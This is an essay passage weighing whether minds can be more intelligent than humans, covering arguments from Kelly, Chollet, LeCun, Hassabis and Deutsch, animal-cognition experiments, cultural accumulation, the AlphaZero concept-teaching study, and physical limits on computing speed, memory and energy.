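In The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has no single measure, so nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by it. He compares intelligence to a symphony, which varies in pitch, melody and tempo as well as loudness. He thinks people wrongly picture it as loudness alone, with a mouse at the quiet end and a genius at the loud end. A squirrel, for example, can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could match, but is dim in other respects. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

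He is probably right about the parrot and the octopus, but that doesn't mean no two minds can be compared. Suppose Ann scores 9, 8 and 7 on three tests, Ben scores 5, 6 and 4, and Cat scores 3, 7 and 2. We can't rank Ben and Cat without deciding how much each test matters, but Ann ranks above both whatever we decide, because she scores higher on every test.

Kelly's second argument is that no mind could be in Ann's position. "You cannot optimize every dimension," he writes, and a machine that does everything will always lose to specialists. This is true when resources are fixed, because whatever a designer uses for one ability is not available for another. But a larger machine can contain the specialists, plus a part that decides which of them should handle each problem. That part may be hard to build, and Kelly could fairly ask for evidence that it would work well. Even so, his trade-off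 only limits what a mind of a given size can do.

He also predicts that machines will exceed people in many dimensions, but that no single machine will be better than people at everything they do. That prediction is clear and could prove false, so the idea of a machine better than people at everything must be meaningful.

### No free lunch

Chollet's 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* used the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The theorem states that no problem-solving method does better than chance when we average its results over all possible problems. Chollet argued that an octopus specialises in being an octopus, and a human in being human.

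Three coin flips are enough to show why the theorem is true. There are eight possible sequences, and we count each once. You see the first two flips and have to predict the third. If you see two heads, the sequence is either heads-heads-heads or heads-heads-tails, so whatever you predict is right in one case and wrong in the other. The same goes for the other three openings, so every method is right in exactly four of the eight sequences. Longer sequences work the same way. After a thousand heads in a row, as many sequences continue with tails as with heads.

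In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky replies that our world was not drawn at random from all possible ones. In our world, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times will almost certainly land heads again, and an electron's charge will be the same tomorrow as it is today. Averaged over all possible worlds, a method that learns from the past does no better than guessing, but it does much better in this one.

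He compares several ways of predicting flips. One gives heads a 73% chance on every flip. Laplace's rule, which the last section used for animal traits, estimates the chance of heads from how often it has come up so far. A person can also notice a repeating pattern. The table shows how often each method would be right in the long run if it were always used to guess the likelier side.

| | Always expects 73% heads | Laplace's rule | Laplace's rule plus pattern-spotting |
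|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | 7% | 93% | 93% |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeating | 33% | 67% | 100% |

Each method does at least as well as the one to its left in every row, so we can rank them without assigning weights. The theorem still holds, because some sequences repeat for a long time and then stop just when a method that looks for patterns would predict they'll continue. Such sequences are rare in nature but more common in contests, where an opponent who knows how you predict can try to fool you, so the reply is a little weaker there.

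Legg and Hutter answer the theorem in much the same way. It assumes that every problem counts equally, but their measure gives more weight to simpler environments.

The reply refutes the claim that no mind can be more general than another, but it does not establish how much more general than a person a mind could be. Yudkowsky's list ends with Solomonoff induction, a method that can learn any pattern a short program could generate. It is more general than a person, but like AIXI it is uncomputable, so it does not show how general a real machine could be.

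### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

Two well-known AI researchers had the same argument in public in December 2025. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. He said that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He had made the same point in an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, where he called human intelligence "quite specialized" and said his group at Meta avoided the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for that reason.

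Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". He said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and argued that brains are extremely general because they can in principle learn anything a computer can compute (a claim discussed in the next section).

LeCun defended himself by counting possible tasks, and a smaller example illustrates his argument. An 8-by-8 grid of black and white squares can form about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different patterns. If a task consists of answering yes or no to each pattern, there are 2 to the power of 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible tasks. A brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ connections, and even if each one stored ten bits, the brain could be in only about 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ states. With so few states, it could perform only a tiny fraction of those tasks from memory.

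The count is sound, but the result would be much the same for any machine of realistic size, given a slightly larger grid. Most of the tasks it includes are also ones that nobody would want to do, in which the right answers follow no pattern. LeCun is right that people are specialised compared with everything that could be asked of a mind, and Hassabis is also right that they are general compared with other animals.

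LeCun and several co-authors have since argued in a paper that evolution specialised human intelligence and that we cannot see our own blind spots (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*). They propose that AI should instead aim for a system that can learn to exceed people "at anything important that we can do". In 2026 LeCun also endorsed the idea that intelligence is what you do when you don't know (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, 2026). This idea is close to Chollet's emphasis on learning. Hassabis has kept the word "general", and said at a Google event that year that AGI was possible within five years.

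People who deny that human intelligence is general often do so to cast doubt on superhuman machines, as Kelly and Chollet do. LeCun draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that if evolution fitted the human mind to a narrow range of problems, something else could beat it on many problems.

### Better without a scale

Neither LeCun's goal for AI nor the comparison between Ann and Ben requires a unit of intelligence. One mind is better than another if it does at least as well on every task that matters and clearly better on some. This holds however we weight the tasks or rescale the scores. AI Impacts' definition of superhuman AI is slightly looser, since it requires AI to match humans at virtually all tasks.

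This way of comparing minds has two weaknesses. It cannot rank two minds when each is better at something important, so it cannot rank a person against a calculator. It also requires somebody to decide which tasks matter, and people may revise the list after seeing the results. Legg and Hutter recall that memory and arithmetic once seemed to be hallmarks of human intelligence, until machines could do them easily and people stopped counting them. If a task is dropped each time a machine wins at it, people will always rank first, so the list has to be settled before the comparison.

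Once the list of tasks is fixed, the claim that human intelligence is near a peak means that no possible mind could do much better than the best people at those tasks. The gap for each task is measured in its own terms, such as games won, errors made or diseases cured, so human intelligence could be near the peak for some tasks and far below it for others.

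## Whether humans crossed a final threshold

People who think intelligence is unlike speed and sight often believe that our ancestors crossed a final threshold, from minds that can learn a few kinds of thinking to minds that can learn every kind. In their view, no other animal has crossed it, and there is no higher threshold to cross. They think of minds as similar to computers, where a slow machine can run any program that a fast one can, given enough memory and time. On this view, a later mind might think faster or remember more than a person, but a patient person could reach any idea it had.

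If that is right, a better mind could finish any fixed list of tasks sooner and with fewer mistakes, but it could not do anything that people can't. The view combines a claim about animals with a claim about minds better than ours, which nobody has observed. Psychologists can test the first claim, but the second needs a separate argument, which proponents often don't give.

### Darwin's difference in degree

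In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the human mind differs from the minds of other animals in degree and not in kind. He still called the difference "enormous" and said it would remain immense even if apes had improved as much as dogs have since they were wolves, as the psychologist Derek Penn quotes him in the slides *why are we so odd?!* (2011). Rockets and symphonies are evidence of a huge gap, which Darwin had already granted, so they don't refute his claim.

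Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that Darwin was wrong to see the gap between human and animal minds as one of degree. They accept that animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as whether two shapes look alike, but claim that only people reason about relations between relations. Even a preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. Birds don't look like dogs, and nests don't look like doghouses, so the child must be comparing the roles they play. Penn and colleagues think the same ability underlies maps, grammar and theories about unobservable causes.

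### Tests of relations between relations

The usual test is relational matching. An animal sees a sample pair and has to choose another pair whose items are related in the same way. An animal shown AA should pick BB over CD, and one shown EF should pick GH over JJ. The correct pair never shares an item with the sample, so matching shapes doesn't help. Chimpanzees, orangutans, baboons and even pigeons have passed some version of this test.

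Penn and colleagues think it is easier to pass by judging how varied each display looks and choosing the one that is about as varied as the sample. They cite an experiment by Fagot and colleagues (2001) that can distinguish the two methods. Two baboons and two people learned to match arrays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different, and both species could apply the rule to new icons. The experimenters then cut the sample to two icons, which made almost no difference to how well the people did. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different.

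Entropy, a standard measure of variety, predicts this pattern. Identical icons have an entropy of 0 bits, however many there are. Sixteen different icons have log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and two different icons have log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Cutting the number of icons from sixteen to two therefore lowers the entropy of a "different" display by three quarters and leaves that of a "same" display at 0. An animal that judges by variety should struggle on exactly the trials where the baboons did. Variety affects people's answers too, but most people distinguish sharply between no difference and any difference.

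Other baboons had learned to judge whether two objects looked the same and, separately, to sort food from other things. They then needed an average of 14,576 more trials to learn to judge whether two objects were the same kind of thing, both food or both not food, with 80% accuracy on new pairs. An animal with a general idea of sameness should have learned faster.

The best evidence that an animal can reason by analogy comes from one chimpanzee, Sarah. Experimenters reported in 1981 that she could judge that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. Twenty years later, a second team gave her problems with geometric shapes and found she was counting how many features changed. She treated a change of colour and shape as the same as a change of size and shading, because each involved two features. Nobody has repeated the can-opener result with Sarah or any other animal.

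Chimpanzees have also had mixed results with scale models. Seven chimpanzees watched an experimenter hide a miniature can of soda in a model one seventh the size of a real room or enclosure, then searched the real space for a real can. Six did better than chance, but they could have done this by remembering which miniature object hid the can and looking behind the real version. When all the hiding places looked alike and only their positions differed, two of the seven beat chance. Even those two might have learned each place separately, because the four positions never changed. Children can use such models by age three.

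Animals do more than repeat whatever earned a reward. Lazareva and colleagues (2004) taught eight hooded crows to choose card A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and then gave them many extra trials that rewarded choosing D over E. A bird guided only by rewards should prefer D to B. Some of the crows saw a circle under each card they chose, and the circles shrank steadily from A to E. Those crows preferred B, so they had probably formed some idea of the whole series. Penn and colleagues accept this, but reply that putting things in order is easier than understanding why the order must hold.

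Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) can find a simpler explanation for every animal success they review. This is reasonable case by case, but it makes it hard to say what result would change their minds. The people in these studies also had years of language and schooling. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, replied that nobody knows which early experiences prepare children for relational thought, and that animals given those experiences might do better. Gentner and Christie (2008) accepted the gap but argued that language and other symbols play a central part in producing it. If they are right, people learn some of what separates them from apes.

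I don't think the experiments are conclusive, but they make a real break between humans and other animals likely. Penn and colleagues describe that break by comparing brains to a *physical symbol system*, a machine that stores symbols and combines them by rules, whatever the symbols stand for. They say that humans and animals differ in how closely their brains approximate such a system. If human brains only approximate it, another mind could come closer, and would be better than humans at the ability that sets humans apart from apes.

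### General intelligence in mice and monkeys

Some researchers look for continuity between humans and other animals in the g factor, the tendency of scores on different tests to rise together. They have reported a g factor in mice, dogs, several primates and some birds. It typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in scores, according to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, which adds that its mechanism may differ between species. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, took such results as possible signs of general intelligence. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, replied that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction from which nobody can infer how minds work or evolved.

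Neither side's answer would settle whether there is a threshold, because a g factor only compares members of the same species. Mice could have a g factor for mazes and people could have one for vocabulary and algebra, even if no amount of extra maze-solving ability would let a mouse do algebra.

Tests that give the same problems to several species are more useful. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes a well-known set designed by Herrmann and colleagues. Children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about physical objects, but far better on problems that involved other individuals. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012), 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes on the same tests. These results suggest that children begin with an advantage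 in learning from others. They don't show what abilities children eventually develop, since the chimpanzees averaged ten years old and the children had most of their development ahead of them.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's counts of brain cells also support continuity between humans and other primates. She concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. A larger brain might still be able to do something quite new. But if more neurons of the usual kind gave humans new abilities, adding still more might do the same again, so the gap between humans and other primates would be a poor reason to think intelligence can go no further.

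### How much is culture?

Human achievements may be a bad guide to the abilities of individual brains. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks brought from across the oceans. His advantage comes from discoveries that Alice and everyone after her made, shared and saved. Grace argues that a single human-level mind without these discoveries would achieve almost nothing, and would perhaps need millions of lifetimes to make a piece of rope.

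The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the fullest case for this in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. The forum post *Limits to Learning*, which builds on the book, cites Arctic explorers who starved because they didn't know how the Inuit hunted, dressed and built shelters. It also points out that generations of Romans, no less intelligent than we are, never invented our numerals.

Children who grow up among educated people can learn physics, but no chimpanzee can, however it is raised. Something about the human brain lets people learn from a culture. The post's conclusion that the difference in individual intelligence between people and chimpanzees is "small to none" therefore goes too far. Still, a simple model shows that the difference need not be large.

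Suppose each generation makes one discovery and passes on a fraction r of everything it knows. Its stock of knowledge settles where losses equal gains:

K = 1 / (1 − r)

A species that passes on half of what it knows settles at 2 discoveries, one that passes on 90% settles at 10, and one that passes on 99% settles at 100. If a species passes on everything, its knowledge grows forever. Real cultures are more complicated, since a larger population makes more discoveries and old knowledge helps people find new knowledge. But the model shows how a modest improvement in memory or imitation could separate a species that makes simple tools from one that goes to the Moon, without their minds being different in kind.

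If culture produced most of the gap between people and apes, that gap is weak evidence of how much individual minds can vary, though it is often offered as proof that the range of intelligence is wide. Nor can it prove the opposing claim that individual human minds crossed a final threshold. Grace adds that machines would probably be better than people at taking in shared knowledge and at coordinating, though she calls this a guess.

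### A break below is not a ceiling above

Even if there was a threshold that only humans crossed, important advances could still lie above human intelligence. The Wright brothers crossed a threshold in 1903, from no powered aeroplane flight to some, with a first flight of 37 metres. Nobody could invent the aeroplane again, but almost all the improvement in aeroplanes was still to come.

A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* argues that people are probably only just intelligent enough to take over the world, because a less intelligent ancestor that could have done it would have done so sooner. If evolution raised intelligence slowly and culture then took off quickly, the first species to cross the threshold would be near the bottom of the range above it. This assumes that culture took off as soon as people were intelligent enough. If it also required a milder climate or larger groups, people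 might already have been well past the threshold when it began.

Magnus Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) that people differ from chimpanzees by two "zero-to-one" steps, symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology. Before symbolic language there was no physics, and now physicists can predict the motions of the planets very accurately. A greater mind could improve those predictions only slightly. In biology too, he thinks no later advance can match the leap from knowing nothing about evolution to knowing the basics.

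Vinding uses this to argue against the idea that machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem unable to understand anything abstract, while people can reason about many possible minds. He also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who points out that we can already calculate how much computing a machine the size of a solar system could do.

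He is right that an educated person is not in a chimpanzee's position. But any first step can happen only once, so being unable to repeat the step to language doesn't show that there are no others. His own account includes two such steps, one after the other. Our inability to name the next one is also weak evidence against it, since an animal without language could not have named language. Naam's example also concerns general limits, and a person who can calculate how much computing a vast machine does would still have no idea what it had discovered.

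*How Smart Are Humans?* develops the same idea in a scenario it labels free speculation. In this scenario, people have an inborn capacity for complex language but are otherwise only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, say 1.5 times. Language would then explain most of our success, and because machines could not gain that advantage a second time, they might become "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

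The scenario fits much of the evidence about culture, and I think it deserves more weight than its label suggests. Its weak point is the assumption that language is the last improvement in how minds share knowledge. The commenter who thinks people are only just intelligent enough also notes that it is very hard to train a student to the level of an exceptional teacher, while machines could copy an expert's mind with far less loss of knowledge and skill, and might even merge two minds. The post's author agrees that copying and speed would give machines enormous advantages, and says only that these are different from greater intelligence. That distinction may not matter much to anyone who wants to know what a mind can achieve.

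A machine might also surpass humans without taking any of the steps humans took. In *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that Deep Blue found winning chess moves in a very different way from Garry Kasparov. Even if our ancestors crossed a unique threshold, other methods may produce the same results or better ones.

### Universal machines and universal explainers

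One argument, if it works, does show that no higher intelligence is different in kind from ours. It starts with Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary machine modelled on a clerk calculating with pencil and paper. The machine has an endless tape divided into squares and a finite table of rules. At each step it reads the symbol in one square, and the table determines what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which rule it follows next.

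Turing showed that one such machine can imitate all the others. Given another machine's table on its tape, the universal machine looks up each rule and carries it out. This is why one laptop can run a word processor, a calculator and a chess program. It also means that, given unlimited time and memory, no ordinary computer can solve a problem that the others can't. A person with enough paper can follow the table too, which is what Hassabis had in mind when he told LeCun that brains can in principle learn anything computable.

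The physicist David Deutsch built on this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. In outline, his argument runs as follows:

1. The laws of physics allow a universal computer to simulate any physical process, including whatever happens in a brain or an alien mind.
2. People can create new explanations, and not just within some fixed set of subjects.
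3. If another mind understood something that people could not, it would need either better hardware or a better program. Better hardware means more speed and memory, which people can add with paper and computers. A better program is one that people could also learn or run.
4. So no explanation is permanently out of human reach.

Deutsch compares this to number systems. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but ten digits and a rule about position can express every whole number. A small change produced a system with no limit, and no later system could express more whole numbers. If human explanation is like that, no mind could explain more than people can.

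We know that ten digits are enough to write any whole number because we can define the whole numbers and prove it. Nobody has defined the set of all explanations, let alone proved that people can reach every one of them. Turing's result doesn't supply that proof, because a machine can be universal in his sense, as an old home computer is, without explaining anything. Carrying out a program is different from understanding it. A clerk who had never heard of chess could follow a chess program's rules on paper and, given enough time, beat a champion without understanding the game.

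Deutsch knows this, and thinks that people have a kind of program that no such computer has. But then the claim that people can explain everything rests on what they have explained so far. That record is impressive, because brains that evolved among grasslands and other apes have explained stars, germs and prime numbers. Yet it includes only explanations that somebody found, and it would look the same if there were others that no human could grasp.

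### A proof with a trillion steps

Even if Deutsch is right, "in principle" leaves out time, memory and mistakes. Suppose a proof has 10¹² steps, and a person can check one step per second without eating or sleeping. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so the proof takes

10¹² / (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 32,000 years.

A computer that checks a billion steps per second would need about 17 minutes to check a proof of a trillion steps. A person writing out the proof would fill about 330 million pages, if each step adds one symbol and a page holds 3,000 symbols. Even with only one mistake per million steps, the person would make about a million mistakes, any one of which could ruin the proof. Checking each step twice would catch most of them but double the time.

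If the steps could be checked in any order, a million people could divide up the work and finish in less than two weeks, but none of them would have followed the whole proof. Mathematicians already accept a mild version of this. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. People understand why the method works and trust the computer to have checked the cases correctly.

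Deutsch can fairly reply that many long proofs have short explanations that no one has found yet. Some may not, however, and although universality guarantees that a search will eventually find a short explanation if one exists, the search can take longer than a lifetime.

### Is speed all that differs?

Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* is a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A *quality superintelligence* reasons better than any human, not just faster. Deutsch holds that no mind could be better than ours in quality, apart from differences in memory and in what each mind has learned.

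In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge questioned whether speed would be enough. He imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. That seems unlikely, so at least some minds need more than extra time, and perhaps human minds do too.

A defender of universality can reasonably answer that the dog is below the threshold and people are above it, so the theory predicts the dog's failure. But this leaves Vinge's question about people open, because no human has had a thousand years to think. We can only compare different people with roughly equal lifetimes, and some of them find things that the others never do.

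Working memory is a more promising place to look for a difference in quality. Most people can hold only a few unfamiliar items in mind at once. They get around this limit by chunking, or treating several items as one, as when a reader sees a word instead of letters. Penn and colleagues note that chunking makes a relation easier to handle but loses its inner structure. They use this to discount the successes of baboons, but people chunk constantly too. A mind that could keep fifty interacting things in view without chunking might immediately see a pattern that a person would have to discover piece by piece, or would miss.

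A person can write down the fifty things on paper and study them a few at a time, so Deutsch would say the difference is one of memory and speed after all. He may be right, but differences in speed and memory can matter a great deal. A mind 10,000 times as fast as a person would get through a forty-year career in about a day and a half, and would do better on a fixed list of tasks with realistic deadlines. Chalmers would not call it more intelligent, and by that rule people might be at the peak of intelligence while being nowhere near the best that a thinker could do.

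### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero found

Chess offers a rare chance to test whether people can follow ideas they did not find. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that its network contained many human chess concepts, although the program had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already know.

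The researchers compared the lines of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it considered and rejected, and searched its internal activity for patterns that were consistently stronger in the chosen lines. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and kept it only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because they fitted human games as well as they fitted AlphaZero's own, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates. Some of the rejected candidates were already well known or applied to only a single position, so a rejected concept was not necessarily too deep for people.

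Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
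| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster immediately moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the enemy king, then retreated it to that same square. Some moves later, it could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, only because the pawn move had left the king exposed. A strong player can understand every part of this afterwards. One grandmaster called another of AlphaZero's ideas useful but "not natural".

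Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, which seems right. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the players may have learned to expect strange moves. All four players received the teaching, so the study had no control group.

Still, the result mildly supports Deutsch. People had studied chess for centuries without finding these ideas, yet a few of the best players could apparently begin to use them after seeing a handful of examples. The support is only mild because the researchers had chosen concepts that a weaker player could learn, and the grandmasters still missed more than half of the puzzles. The study also left out any part of AlphaZero's strength that comes from calculation, which can't be taught. A champion who understands the bishop move still has to find the next such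 idea alone, in a timed game, against an opponent that finds them routinely.

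## What physics allows

A mind with more speed and memory than a person could finish work that people never would, whether or not we called it more intelligent. The laws of physics limit a machine's speed and memory, and physicists can calculate several of these limits.

### Energy per erased bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must give off heat when it erases information. Suppose a machine resets a bit to 0 without checking whether it was 0 or 1. In physics, two different pasts never lead to exactly the same present, so the difference has to survive somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The *Landauer limit* is the least energy this takes:

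E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, that gives

E = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A single photon of green light carries about 120 times as much energy.

The Landauer limit applies only to steps that lose information. The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees the output can work out the input. The operation AND takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1. Three different inputs give 0, so a 0 doesn't reveal which one went in. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation using only steps that lose no information. This is called reversible computing, and the limit doesn't apply to it. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) reports that engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably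 less energy than ordinary ones.

The physicist David Wolpert is more pessimistic about reversible computing. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he says his colleagues in statistical physics regard it as a non-starter. Nobody has built a large reversible computer, so it is unclear who is right.

### Operations per unit of energy

A second limit concerns speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs a minimum time to change from one state into another that is clearly distinct from it. The most operations it can perform per second is therefore

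2E / πħ

where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. Unlike Landauer's energy, this energy only has to be present in the machine and need not turn into heat.

Lloyd applied the formula to a computer with a mass of one kilogram, which he called the "ultimate laptop". By Einstein's E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the maximum is

2 × (9 × 10¹⁶) / (3.14 × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

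Splitting the work among more parts doesn't raise this total, because each part then has less energy and runs more slowly.

Nobody is likely to build this laptop. It would have to convert all its matter into energy, and its memory would resemble a small thermonuclear explosion at more than half a billion degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. A later paper, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, claims that gravity lowers the maximum by three orders of magnitude for a machine that works on many things at once, and by nine for one that takes its steps in sequence.

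Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit in each atomic nucleus. It has about 10²⁵ nuclei, and each bit could change about 10¹⁵ times a second, which gives 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If every operation erased one bit at body temperature, the machine would need 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 150 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so it would have to compute almost entirely reversibly. Ordinary computers erase bits constantly, so they would reach the Landauer limit long before Margolus and Levitin's.

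### Information in a volume

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory. A sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, R is about 6.2 centimetres and the maximum is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole reaches Bekenstein's limit, and a black hole of one kilogram would be so small that it could hold only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits. Lloyd estimates that his laptop could hold about 10³¹ bits, and that ordinary matter could hold about 10²⁵ at one bit per nucleus.

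A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections. If each stores a few bits, the brain holds around 10¹⁵ bits, ten orders of magnitude less than if it stored one bit per atomic nucleus. But a large memory is useful only if the machine can read it quickly enough. Reading 10²³ bits one after another, at a trillion bits per second, would take thousands of years.

### The speed of light

A signal takes at least d / c to travel a distance d, where c is the speed of light. At 2 gigahertz, or two billion cycles per second, light travels only 15 centimetres per cycle. In a larger machine, one side can't receive a signal from the other within a single cycle, so separate parts must do much of the work and exchange results less often.

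Signal delay limits the brain much more than it limits a machine. The brain's fastest fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, so a signal takes 1.25 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain. Light travels 375 kilometres in that time. A machine the size of a small country could therefore exchange signals between its two sides about as quickly as a brain can. Signal delay alone is no reason to think that extra size stops helping at 1.4 kilograms, the approximate mass of a human brain.

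### Where the brain stands

A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. At the Landauer limit, this could pay for

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second.

Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. Rough counts suggest that this happens 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ times per second in the whole brain. At that rate, the brain uses enough energy per signal to erase 7 million to 70 million bits at the minimum energy physics allows.

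The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 how much computing a machine would need to do what a brain does. He measured it in *floating-point operations* (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%. His estimates from the brain's known mechanisms ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

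The figure of 7 × 10²¹ counts lost bits, while 10¹⁵ counts steps of arithmetic, so their ratio doesn't show that the brain is seven million times less efficient than physics allows. A step that combines two 8-bit numbers into one loses at least eight bits, and a step on longer numbers loses more. A synaptic event, which is neither a lost bit nor a step of arithmetic, releases thousands of molecules and sets off changes inside the receiving cell, and nobody knows how many of those changes matter for thinking.

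The physicists Open Philanthropy interviewed for Carlsmith's project were cautious for similar reasons. In *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank accepts that the Landauer limit caps the brain's erasures but doubts that FLOP are the right unit. He adds that some processes in the brain may be almost reversible, in which case a count of erasures would miss them. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks the brain's computation is very unlikely to come near the limit, since living things sometimes use billions of molecules to send roughly five bits. The physicist Jared Kaplan compared the method to using the world's population as an upper limit on fraudulent votes in an American election.

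A rough comparison is still possible despite these warnings. The third row is calculated from Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain, assuming that each operation erases ten bits.

| | Brain | Present computers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rate (times per second) | 200 | 2 billion | about 10¹⁵ in ordinary matter |
| Signal speed (metres per second) | 120 | up to about 150 million | 300 million |
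| Efficiency (FLOP per joule) | about 5 × 10¹³ | about 10¹³ | about 3 × 10¹⁹, unless reversible |

Computers are far ahead of the brain in the first two rows and slightly behind in the third, where both are about six orders of magnitude from the limit.

### Ten thousand times faster

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an artificial mind could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. A transistor that switches two billion times a second is ten million times as fast as a neuron that fires 200 times a second. They allow a thousand successive transistor switches for the work of each neural pulse, which leaves a factor of 10,000. Their own figures for the two rates are rounder but give the same answer.

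A thousand switches sounds generous, but it covers only a neuron's pulse, not the steps that determine whether the neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows how many transistors those steps would take, but they would be surprised if the steps needed well over a thousand switches in sequence. Their estimate seems reasonable, because a brain does most of its work in parallel.

A more serious problem is that fast switching doesn't help if the data arrive slowly. Most computers keep their memory apart from their processors. The writer Jacob Cannell estimates that moving 10¹⁵ bits, about as much as a brain stores, over three centimetres of ordinary wire takes about 3,000 joules. Doing so 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A mind 10,000 times as fast would need 3 gigawatts for memory access alone, the output of several large power stations. Today's chips use less energy by using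 each number they fetch for many calculations at once. This helps them run many copies of a mind at ordinary speed but doesn't make any one copy faster.

A machine could avoid most of this data movement by storing each number next to the circuit that uses it, as a brain does. The hard-wired circuits that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine are closer to this design. They say their example illustrates what is physically possible and isn't a prediction. The figure of 10,000 holds up well as a claim about physics. Their further claim that 2025 computing hardware would be enough is much weaker, because it ignores the demands of moving data.

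### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

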